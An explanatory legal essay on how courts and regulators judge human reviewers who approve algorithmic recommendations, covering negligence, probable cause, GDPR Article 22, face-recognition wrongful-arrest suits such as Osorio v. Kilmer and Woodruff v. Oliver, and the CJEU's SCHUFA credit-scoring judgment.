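# How courts judge human reviewers who defer to algorithmic recommendations

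## What the law asks about a person who approves a machine's recommendation

Many organisations now have a person approve decisions that a computer system recommends. Police officers do this with face matches, bank staff with credit scores, managers with rankings of job applicants, and doctors with marked-up scans. This person, the reviewer, can also depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. When the system is wrong and the reviewer goes along with it, a court or regulator may have to decide whether the reviewer did enough. No general law covers reviewers, and courts judge the same kind of approval by quite different standards depending on who complains and under which body of law.

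The legal question depends on the kind of case. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system flagged a gambler, Jason Killinger, as a "100 percent match" for another man, and a police officer, Richard Jager, put Killinger under arrest for 12 hours. Killinger sued Jager, and Futurism reported that a federal judge later let Killinger add the city as a defendant. In a suit over an arrest like this one, the main issue is whether the officer knew enough to make it. Jager clearly made the decision, so a court doesn't need to ask whether a human did. But if a European bank had refused Killinger a loan based on a score, a data protection authority would start by asking whether a human made the decision. If an employer had rejected applicants using software that worked worse for one ethnic group, a court could find discrimination even if the manager had studied every recommendation carefully.

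### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Most of these disputes stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong output, as Jager did. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something the system did not flag, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software left unmarked on a scan. Experimenters have found both in trained professionals.

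Errors of omission are probably harder to bring to court than errors like a wrong face match, which leaves a record of the output and the officer who acted on it. When a system fails to raise an alert, there is no such record, and the injured person has to show that a reviewer working properly would have noticed the problem unprompted.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives several reasons why people defer to computer recommendations. The recommendations can seem infallible, and following them lets people shift responsibility away from themselves. Reviewers may also lack the time, context or skill to judge the individual case, and so approve outputs without examining their merits. This rubber-stamping need not involve any bias toward the system. A clerk with thirty seconds per file may distrust the system and still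 approve everything, in which case the fault lies mostly with whoever set the workload.

It is hard to prove whether a reviewer deliberated, because the approval looks the same either way. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about an output can satisfy a rule that requires only approval, while a one-word approval can follow real deliberation. Lumbroso proposes recording, with each consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it, so that an outsider has something to test. The paper is about supervising software agents, but a judge trying to reconstruct a detective's reasoning has much the same problem.

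### Negligence: was the reviewer reasonably careful?

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused them harm. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonable person or professional in the same position. If a doctor follows a diagnostic system's mistaken recommendation, the court therefore asks what a reasonable doctor would have done with that output and that patient. The system's error does not by itself make the doctor liable.

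In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea as an inequality. Skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. To apply this to review, one has to add the chance that checking would catch the error. Suppose a system is wrong about one person in a hundred, a proper check would catch half of those errors, and each error costs its victim $50,000. The check is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $250 a case, and a reviewer who could do it in ten minutes ought to. Courts seldom do the sum literally, but it shows why a reviewer's duty depends on their ability to spot mistakes as well as on how often the machine makes them. Causation raises the same point. If even a careful reviewer would have missed the error, a careless one did not cause the harm.

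The injured person can sue the reviewer but more often sues the employer, which is liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work. The employer may also be negligent itself, for instance if it gave reviewers no training. A claim against the vendor is usually based on a defect in the product or its warnings. When the reviewer works for the US federal government, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally makes the United States the defendant in place of the employee.

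Negligence law offers little help to someone in Killinger's position. New York courts, for example, do not recognise a claim for negligent arrest, and people wrongly arrested by US police mostly rely on constitutional claims instead.

### Probable cause: were there enough facts to act?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable seizures, and an arrest is a seizure. To make one, police need probable cause, meaning enough facts for a reasonable officer to believe that this person committed a crime. The test depends on what the officer knew, regardless of how much work went into the case. Independent evidence, which does not derive from the system's output, is therefore very important when an arrest begins with a match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in *Osorio v. Kilmer*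 that an uncorroborated match was not enough.

How much evidence police need may depend on what they want to do. Searches and arrests are usually assumed to require the same amount, but Abelson (2025), in *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, argues that the Supreme Court also implicitly weighs the degree of intrusion. If that is right, a match could justify a modest search but not a night in jail.

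Claimants usually sue the individual officer under a federal statute known as Section 1983. Officers are liable only for their own conduct. In a suit by a man named Konate over a drunk-driving arrest, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky threw out the claims over the stop, arrest and charging against one official who had taken no part in those events. A city is liable under Section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, although in practice cities tend to pay the damages their officers owe. Claimants therefore sue several parties at once. ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* describes a suit by a man named Dillon against the officers responsible, two local police agencies, and the sheriff's office in another county that runs the statewide face recognition system.

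Officers also have qualified immunity, a defence that private reviewers lack. It protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right, which usually means that earlier decisions had made the illegality plain to any reasonable officer. New technology helps the defendant, because the first officer to misuse a tool can say that no court had yet ruled on it. The claimant can respond by describing the right more generally, as a right not to be arrested without probable cause, and arguing that the use of the tool makes no difference.

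Sometimes the prosecution bears the consequence without anyone having to sue. In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a man accused of drunk driving after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report. The judge did not find probable cause, according to Henderson (2026) in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*. The case could still return to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

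### Article 22 of the GDPR: did a human decide at all?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way. "Processing" includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links the rule to human dignity, on the grounds that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

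There are three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if

- it is necessary for a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the person has explicitly consented.

Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, even where an exception applies.

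A human reviewer who takes part before a decision is made may take that decision outside Article 22, while one who steps in afterwards is one of the safeguards that make an automated decision lawful. Organisations therefore have an incentive to fake the early kind of review, by having a clerk sign off on the machine's output and then claiming that the article doesn't apply.

The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by Europe's data protection authorities through the Article 29 Working Party, state that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement". Privacy International (2017) welcomed this line but asked for a firmer boundary because it was worried about two loan examples in the draft. In one, a human decides whether to grant the loan using a machine-produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides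 and the applicant is told the result without any meaningful human input. Only the second is a solely automated decision, but a human who always follows the profile gives applicants the same results. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the guidelines say that oversight must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data.

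Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* records that the authorities also read the "right not to be subject" as a prohibition, which binds the organisation whether or not anyone complains. The wording could instead mean that the rule applies only when a person objects.

The European Commission proposed to rewrite the article, and the campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among the member states then left the change out. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the governments settled their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had none at that point. The 2016 text therefore remained in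 force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it with its own provisions.

Article 22 puts its duties on the data controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data. Regulators can fine the controller, rather than the clerk who clicked "approve", up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor can also fall under the article, as a credit agency did in the SCHUFA case. A parallel rule for European police, Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them with safeguards. If a European detective merely forwarded a face match for arrest, the case could raise questions about both whether there were grounds for the arrest and whether any human had really decided on it.

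### Public law: did the official use their own judgment?

When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, that official has to make it. In the English case *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister. The same reasoning applies quite well when an official defers to a risk score instead of another minister. Officials may take advice, including a machine's, so long as they remain willing to reject it. US courts apply a similar principle under the Administrative Procedure Act, setting aside federal agency action that is arbitrary or lacks a reasoned explanation.

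The defendant is the public body or the office-holder in an official capacity. A successful claimant typically gets the decision set aside and made again rather than money, and the new decision may well be the same. A claim can succeed even if the machine's recommendation was correct, because an official who adopts a recommendation without thinking about it has failed to do the job.

### Disparate impact: was the outcome discriminatory?

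Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. European lawyers call it indirect discrimination. As Zuiderveen Borgesius explains, the claimant typically uses statistics to show that a practice that seems neutral puts the group at a disadvantage. The organisation can then defend the practice as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. US employment law has a comparable defence of business necessity.

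A reviewer's diligence matters little here, because nobody can see a statistical pattern in a single file. In the 1980s a British medical school sorted applicants with a program built from its past admissions decisions, and the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. A staff member who compared any one result with the school's past practice would have found nothing odd.

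Human review can even add to racial disparity. Lumbroso cites research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges given identical risk scores used their discretion in ways that differed by race. Researchers saw the pattern only when they looked at the decisions in aggregate.

The employer, lender or landlord that adopted the practice is the obvious defendant, and courts are still deciding whether the vendor is also liable. Individual reviewers rarely feature in these cases. The claim also needs a statute that provides for it, because equal protection under the US Constitution requires proof of discriminatory intent.

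### What an early ruling decides

Many of these cases end or pause well before a verdict, so it is easy to read too much into them. US defendants often begin with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claimant would lose even if the facts in the complaint were true. A judge who denies the motion has decided only that the claim is legally possible. In Konate's suit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky refused to dismiss the claims against the arresting officer because body-camera video did not categorically rebut Konate's account. The court did not find that the account was true. An officer who is denied qualified immunity on a motion to dismiss can generally raise it again once the evidence is in.

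A court can dismiss a claim too soon. Bloomberg Law's *Man Wrongly Labeled as Double Murderer Wins Revival of Tort Suit* (2025) describes a former prisoner who sued the government over a report that wrongly identified him as a murderer. An appeals court revived one of his claims, even assuming he did not yet have enough evidence of causation for a trial.

Summary judgment comes later, usually after the parties have exchanged evidence. The judge may grant it only where there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact", under the federal rule that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) applied to a dispute over a search warrant. A grant decides the claim, subject to appeal. In *Willis v. City of Bakersfield*, the claimant had to show that the arrest lacked probable cause, and the appeals court upheld summary judgment for the detective and the city. A denial means that there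 is something for a jury to resolve.

A settlement can change what reviewers do, but it doesn't decide any question of law, and a defendant may pay simply to avoid the cost of a trial. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 to Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a false face match, and to change how its officers use the technology. No other police force has to follow those terms.

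The preliminary ruling is an EU procedure and has little to do with the American stages. A national court hearing a case asks the Court of Justice of the European Union what a piece of EU law means. The answer binds the national court, and in practice courts across the Union follow it. The national court, not the Court of Justice, then finds the facts, including what the bank's staff did with the score, and decides who wins.

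## Police officers who arrest on a face match: Osorio and Woodruff

In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ruled for a police officer who had obtained a warrant for the wrong woman after a face match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a detective over the same sort of mistake. The rulings can be reconciled by what happened after each false match. In Michigan the victim of the crime picked the wrong woman out of a photo lineup, whereas the Kentucky detective, if the facts alleged are true, did no further checking. Nobody in either case seriously defended arresting people on a match alone, but it is harder to say whether the Michigan lineup added anything to the match.

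### How a face search works

A face search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a faceprint, a set of measurements of the features and the distances between them. It then compares this with a gallery of faceprints made from photos of identified people, such as arrest or driving licence photos. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the highest scorers as candidates. The right person may be anywhere on that list or missing from it, according to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which the civil liberties group filed as an outside party in the Michigan case.

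Nothing in this procedure establishes that the culprit is in the gallery. The software ranks whoever is there, and somebody always comes first. Police can set a minimum score below which the software returns nobody, but this helps less than one might expect when the gallery is large. Suppose the minimum lets through only one stranger in 100,000. In a gallery of 10 million people,

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

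strangers will still pass, whether or not the culprit is in there too.

Larger galleries also contain closer lookalikes, so an officer who compares the still with the top candidate's photo will usually see a resemblance. The resemblance is weak evidence, because the software searched the whole gallery for one.

The quality of the probe image also matters. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) for Robert Williams, the Detroit man wrongly accused of shoplifting, says that errors are more likely when the picture is grainy, the lighting is bad or the face is turned away from the camera. It adds that the technology is especially unreliable on Black people. The complaint also quotes James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, as saying that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. This was an offhand estimate from 2020, not a measured error rate, and software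 has improved since. But it does suggest that the department knew the technology was unreliable on its own.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at Heritage Bank in Florence, Kentucky, apparently using a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and the man left. Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran a still from the bank's security footage through face recognition software. Uniting Now (2026), in *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, reports that the software returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile in another man's name. At least one result had to be wrong unless Osorio was using a second name. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio.

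Osorio alleges that a careful look at the pictures would have ruled him out. He says he and the man at the bank had different haircuts, head shapes and facial features, and had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. Osorio also lived several states away, and Kilmer allegedly did not check whether he had been in Kentucky that day.

Police arrested Osorio in Florida and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for forgery. He spent more than two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2025, after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime. Uniting Now dates his arrest to 9 January 2025 and his release on bond to 24 January, while ID Tech puts the arrest in 2024. The January date is more likely, since Uniting Now gives a full timeline and the attempted fraud took place in 2024.

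Florence police policy treats a face match as a lead that cannot establish identity by itself. A Kentucky law, reproduced by FindLaw, had already required a working group to publish a model policy by January 2024, covering among other things how search results relate to probable cause. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a template that applies the same limit to arrests and search warrants. Breaking a department's rules does not by itself violate the Constitution, but the rules make it hard for a detective to say that the problem was unforeseeable.

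Kilmer did have a warrant, which usually protects an officer because a judge has independently found probable cause. To overcome that protection under a test from the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, the claimant must first show that the officer made false statements or left out important facts, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the false statements from the warrant application and adds the missing facts. If the corrected application would not have shown probable cause, the warrant is no defence.

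In his warrant application, Kilmer wrote that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools" and did not mention face recognition. The judge who signed the warrant was also a reviewer, like a judge who receives a risk score at sentencing, but could review only what Kilmer disclosed. A corrected application would have had to say that software had found a resemblance between a bank still and an old photo of a man in Nebraska, and it's hard to see what else it could have contained.

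Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's claims for false arrest and malicious prosecution. ID Tech reports that Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith also saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have got the warrant with a full account of the facts, and compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions.

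Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, also claimed qualified immunity, arguing that no clearly established law forbade the conduct. Courts had decided very little about face matches by 2024, but Meredith denied immunity at this stage, treating the alleged error as obvious. Officers can appeal such a denial immediately, so a higher court could consider the question before any trial.

### An unchecked number plate

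Courts had faced a similar problem with automated license plate readers. One night in 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and flagged her Lexus as stolen. The number on the alert belonged to a GMC truck. The officers in the car couldn't check the camera's picture in the dark, so they radioed the alert to other officers. Sergeant Ja Han Kim stopped Green without reading her whole plate. Police pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before anyone noticed the mistake.

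Kim argued that it was reasonable to rely on the officers with the camera. A trial judge agreed, but in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed and sent the case back for trial. The court assumed that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself justify even a brief stop, which requires less evidence than an arrest. A jury could find that Kim, who was close enough to read the plate, should have done so. The court also refused qualified immunity at that stage.

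*Green* does not bind judges in Kentucky or Michigan, and a plate is much easier to check than a face, because anyone can read seven characters and see whether the camera got them right, while an officer comparing two photos can only form an impression. The case is still relevant when one officer operates the machine and another acts on the result. Each can assume that the other has checked it, and the Ninth Circuit did not accept that assumption as a complete answer.

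### Woodruff v. Oliver

On 29 January 2023 Laurence Walker told Detroit police that a man had taken his car at gunpoint. Walker had spent part of that day with a woman he had just met. The next day a woman returned Walker's phone to a petrol station. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer on the case, obtained footage of her and asked for a facial recognition search.

According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the search produced 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed these to one lead, Porcha Woodruff. An analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. On 3 February Walker looked at a photo lineup that another detective had prepared using a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff. He picked Woodruff and explained that he had spent several hours with the woman in person. When Oliver asked if he was sure, he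 said he was.

Police had reasons to be cautious about Walker as a witness. He had told them that he drank with the woman, passed out and might have been drugged. At a second interview he added that they had had sex and that her name was Trinidad. Oliver watched more footage from the petrol station and thought that Walker might not have been aware of what was happening around him. Meanwhile, police had caught a man driving the stolen car. When shown a picture of the woman, he also called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. Police could have looked for her among his Facebook friends, a check that did not depend on the software.

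After looking at Woodruff's criminal history, Oliver requested an arrest warrant on 4 February based on Walker's identification. A police captain approved the request, a prosecutor authorised it and a magistrate signed it. Six officials, including the three who had handled the face search, had now approved some part of the case against Woodruff, and none of them seems to have met her.

Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February. She was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her right arm, neither of which fitted the suspect. Oliver realised at once that they had the wrong person, but she had great difficulty acting on this because other people now had the power to override the match. A superior told her to keep the interview short, and she could not reach the prosecutor. At Woodruff's first court appearance, Oliver told the magistrate about the mistake, but the magistrate said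 only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home on bond that evening and then to hospital with contractions. The charges stood until 7 March.

Oliver's conduct after that is harder to defend. Two days after the arrest, she applied for a warrant for Woodruff's phone records, stating that there was probable cause to think they would help the prosecution. She did not mention the pregnancy or the tattoo. A judge signed this warrant too, but police never carried out the search.

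Woodruff sued for false arrest, malicious prosecution and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Detroit left the case by agreement in November 2024, leaving Oliver as the only defendant. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy granted Oliver summary judgment on every remaining claim.

Walker's identification was decisive because the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers both Michigan and Kentucky, has long held that an officer may rely on an eyewitness unless there is an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Courts judge an arrest by the information police had beforehand, so Oliver's discovery at the detention centre could not help Woodruff show that the arrest was unlawful. Levy also based the analysis of probable cause on the final warrant request alone, not on earlier drafts. Identifying the final request took some work because the record contained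 two versions and did not show which one the magistrate had signed.

Oliver and the city both accepted that a face search alone cannot supply probable cause, as the ACLU pointed out in its brief. Levy could therefore rule for Oliver without disagreeing with the principle that Meredith later applied to Kilmer.

### Does a lineup count as independent evidence?

The ACLU argued that Walker's identification resulted from the false match. The software had searched a gallery for someone who looked like the woman on film, and found Woodruff. A detective then put her picture next to five others chosen by hand, which were bound to look less like the culprit. A witness who remembered the culprit fairly well would tend to pick Woodruff because of the same resemblance. On this view, the lineup was too suggestive to count as reliable evidence, and police had nothing else that amounted to probable cause.

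A lineup is informative to the extent that witnesses pick guilty suspects more often than innocent ones. Suppose one face-search lead in four is correct, and a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time if they are in the lineup. If the culprit is absent, the witness picks somebody half the time. In a fair lineup of six, an innocent suspect receives a sixth of those mistaken picks, so the witness chooses them about 8 per cent of the time. Picking the suspect therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by about 7 (60/8.3) and raises the probability of guilt from 25 to about 71 per cent.

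If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness picks 40 per cent of the time, the multiplier drops to 60/40, or 1.5, and the probability of guilt after a pick is only 33 per cent. These figures are invented, and courts refuse to put a percentage on probable cause. But the same pick by an equally confident witness can be much stronger or weaker evidence of guilt depending on how the suspect got into the lineup.

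There are decent replies to this. Walker's memory came from meeting the woman, not from the software. A witness can also reject the lookalike, which makes the lineup a useful check. And police have always put people in lineups because they resemble a suspect, such as when a caller says that a man on the news looks like a neighbour. A face search probably differs from such a tip in degree. A caller knows a few hundred faces, and a large gallery is much more likely to contain an innocent person whom even a good witness would confuse with the culprit.

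The ACLU's argument therefore seems strong on the evidence but weaker as a reason to make Oliver pay damages. She had not chosen the photos. She would have needed to recognize that an apparently ordinary lineup was much weaker evidence than usual, and no court had told her so. The ACLU anticipated this problem and asked Levy to decide whether there was probable cause before turning to qualified immunity. The law will stay unclear if judges keep ruling for officers on the ground that it is unclear.

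None of this persuaded Levy to send the case to a jury. The ACLU had expected her opinion to be the first in the United States to address these questions on a full factual record, since three earlier suits over false matches had settled after the parties exchanged evidence. The opinion carries some weight for that reason, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same district.

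### Detroit's rules after the Williams settlement

Robert Williams brought one of those earlier suits. Detroit police had arrested him in January 2020 over watches stolen from a shop in 2018. They too had followed up a match with a photo lineup, but the person who picked Williams had not been present at the theft. She was a security contractor who had watched the same footage that produced the false match, so her identification was even less independent than Walker's.

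Under the settlement of June 2024, Detroit police may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match and a lineup that follows directly from it. They may not hold a lineup unless independent and reliable evidence already links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases going back to 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

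These rules came sixteen months after Woodruff's arrest. Under them, Oliver could have shown Walker the lineup only if Woodruff's criminal record counted as evidence linking her to the carjacking, which it should not. As of December 2024 the ACLU knew of no other police department with equivalent protections. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

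### Cases in progress

The suit by Dillon, the Florida man mentioned earlier, is mainly about what police left out of the warrant application. *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports that the match dates from 2023 and the arrest came eight months later, so there was no great hurry. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who swore the application knew of several facts in Dillon's favour and omitted them. Police believed the culprit was a "regular" at the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach where the crime took place, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, some 300 miles away. Number-plate records indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The application also omitted the poor quality of the probe image, Dillon's denial and his distinctive features.

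If those allegations are true, Dillon's case is worse than Osorio's in one respect. The Florida police had independent evidence, and it pointed away from their suspect, whereas Kilmer allegedly did not look for any. Dillon's case is still pending.

Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a suit over an arrest linked to a face match, according to ID Tech. In Reno, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have taken up Jason Killinger's case over the casino match (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

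The real number could be much higher, because people can't complain about a search they don't know about. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about face searches, based on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police departments in 15 states. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues for notice and disclosure before trial so that defendants can challenge these identifications, and for expert witnesses who can explain to juries how the identifications go wrong.

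In a Cleveland murder prosecution, police watching street cameras thought a man named Qeyeon Tolbert looked like the gunman in earlier footage, and they got a picture of his face from a convenience store. A detective testified that Tolbert had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", as quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. A face search then returned several people, including Tolbert, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Police obtained a warrant to search Tolbert's home without telling the judge about the face search, and found a gun that they say was the murder weapon.

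The trial judge excluded the evidence from the home. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* attributes that ruling to the failure to disclose the facial recognition search. Prosecutors appealed to the state's Eighth District Court of Appeals. Unlike the others, Tolbert may be the right man. But courts judge a search by what police knew before they made it, so finding a gun does not make a defective warrant valid. Police who trust a match too readily can therefore lose the evidence they need to convict, even when the match is correct.

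### What an officer has to do

Under these rulings, an officer can use a face match to decide whom to investigate, but needs other evidence connecting that person to the crime before making an arrest. When applying for a warrant, the officer should tell the judge that the name came from a face search and disclose any important evidence that points away from the suspect. Under *Green*, an officer should also not skip an easy check on the assumption that a colleague has done it. Good records would help both honest officers and claimants. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells departments in its model policy to keep records of every face examination, in line with the rules on evidence that favours the defence.

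Adding an eyewitness identification to a face match can be enough to protect the officer from damages, even if the identification is weak. If Kilmer had shown the bank teller six photographs and the teller had picked Osorio, Kilmer could have made much the same argument that succeeded for Oliver, provided the warrant application was candid. Osorio would have been just as innocent and would probably still have gone to jail. An officer's own impression seems to count for less, since the Cleveland detective's evidence about clothing and gait did not save the search warrant.

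Officers may not ignore evidence of innocence that they already have, but once they have probable cause, the law generally does not require them to look for more. This gives them little reason to prefer a good check over a quick one. The checks that would have cleared these suspects were not especially demanding. Osorio's employer could have confirmed where he was, and an officer who saw Woodruff before asking for a warrant would probably have noticed that she was heavily pregnant.

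Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, proposes regulating face recognition through special warrants. Requiring a warrant before each search would limit how often police search, but the judge couldn't assess a match that doesn't exist yet. Detroit's rule better addresses the errors in these cases because it requires police to find independent evidence before they show a witness the suspect's face. For officers elsewhere in Michigan, a lineup like Walker's may still be enough.

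## Bank staff who follow a credit score: the SCHUFA judgment

Everyone in the police cases agreed that an officer had decided to make the arrest, but in German lending it was disputed who had decided to refuse a loan. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares the old situation to ping-pong, with the bank blaming the credit score for a refusal and the agency that had calculated the score replying that the decision was the bank's. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough. That depends on how the lender's staff use scores, and German courts have since disagreed about how an applicant could prove this.

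### The refused loan

The agency in the case was SCHUFA, a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany (Huertas, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as those others have.

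A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

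OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether a score could count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. The bank was not a party, and the judgment does not describe how its staff handled OQ's application.

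### How a score became a decision

The Court took the three conditions of Article 22 in turn: a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone as well as acts that change their legal position. The regulation's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the word was broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.

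The Court dealt with the second condition in a single paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated. The Court therefore looked for human involvement in the calculation of the score, where there was none, and did not ask whether anyone at the bank had read the application.

The Court of Justice considered the bank's behaviour only under the third condition, which requires a significant effect on the applicant. According to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice inferred that the score played a determining role and therefore met this condition. It held that scoring is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract.

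The Court treated the credit score as the decision and the loan officer's refusal as one of its effects. This is a slightly strange way to read the article, because an officer who looks at a file and turns down the application would seem to be a human making a decision.

The court's main reason for treating the score itself as a decision was that applicants would otherwise lose protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not owe applicants the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe them one, but it generally would not have the information, because SCHUFA kept its method secret.

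The Court of Justice also agreed with the data protection authorities that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. SCHUFA therefore needed an exception, most likely a national law authorising its scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany had such a law, since the existing provision regulated the use of scores but did not mention their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. About two years later, PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reported that the final judgment was still outstanding.

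### What counts as following the score

Under this ruling, what a bank does in practice can matter more than its rules. Even if its loan officers have full authority to approve a customer with a poor score, the score probably counts as the decision if they almost never do so. The test is how much the lender relies on the score, so an officer who reads each file for an hour and then follows the score is in the same position as one who follows it without reading the file.

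The legal consequences fall mainly on the agency, which does not employ the loan officers and cannot see their files. In response to the judgment, SCHUFA pointed out that it already advised customers not to base a decision solely on its score, but a lender can follow that advice and still draw strongly on the score.

If the bank does not know why an applicant's score is low, its staff cannot check the calculation. They can only compare the score with other evidence, such as the applicant's income, and decide which to believe. When they follow the score, it is hard to tell whether they are showing automation bias or reasonably believe that SCHUFA knows something the bank doesn't.

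It is also hard to measure deference from the refusal rate, because staff may have other reasons to refuse an applicant. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's threshold and its staff refuse 950 of them. If 900 had too little income to repay the loan, any careful lender would have refused them without seeing a score. Only the other 100 cases help to show whether the staff deferred to the score, and the staff approved 50 of those. If all 1,000 had been sound borrowers apart from their scores, the same refusal rate would have meant that the staff followed the score against the other evidence 95 per cent of the time.

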